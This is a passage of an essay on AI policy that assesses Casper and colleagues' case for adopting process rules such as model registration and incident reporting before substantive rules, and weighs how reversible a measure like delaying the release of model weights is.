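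Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use. Process regulation sets procedures developers must follow, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 process measures they list, and the United States had adopted one.

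They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't settle the argument. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking kills, and the industry was denying it. No comparable evidence exists yet for the most severe AI risks, and honest people can disagree about what it would show.

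Casper and colleagues are most convincing on process rules. Anyone who wants harm demonstrated first should want companies to report it, because otherwise it may never be demonstrated. But they underestimate the burden when they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". A small developer may have no staff to do the paperwork, and a regulator that receives thousands of reports may not read them. Regulators should ask for fewer and better records, such as the number of uses and the date the company discovered each incident.

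Process rules don't resolve the dispute over catastrophic harms, because better reporting can't produce a measured rate for something that has never happened. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, offers a more useful test than Casper and colleagues acknowledge in their criticism of it. It proposes a high standard of evidence for policies that are "highly committal", which implies that governments may act on weaker evidence when they can easily reverse the decision. A three-month delay to one release, for example, commits a government to much less than a permanent licensing system does.

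The same test should apply to releases. A government that delays the publication of a model's weights can lift the delay if its concerns prove groundless, though people will have lost some months of use. Once the weights are published, it can't take them back, even if the model proves dangerous. On that reasoning, a developer should need stronger evidence to publish the weights of a possibly dangerous model than a government needs to ask for a short delay. How much stronger depends on what people lose by waiting, which may be a great deal if the model repairs security flaws.
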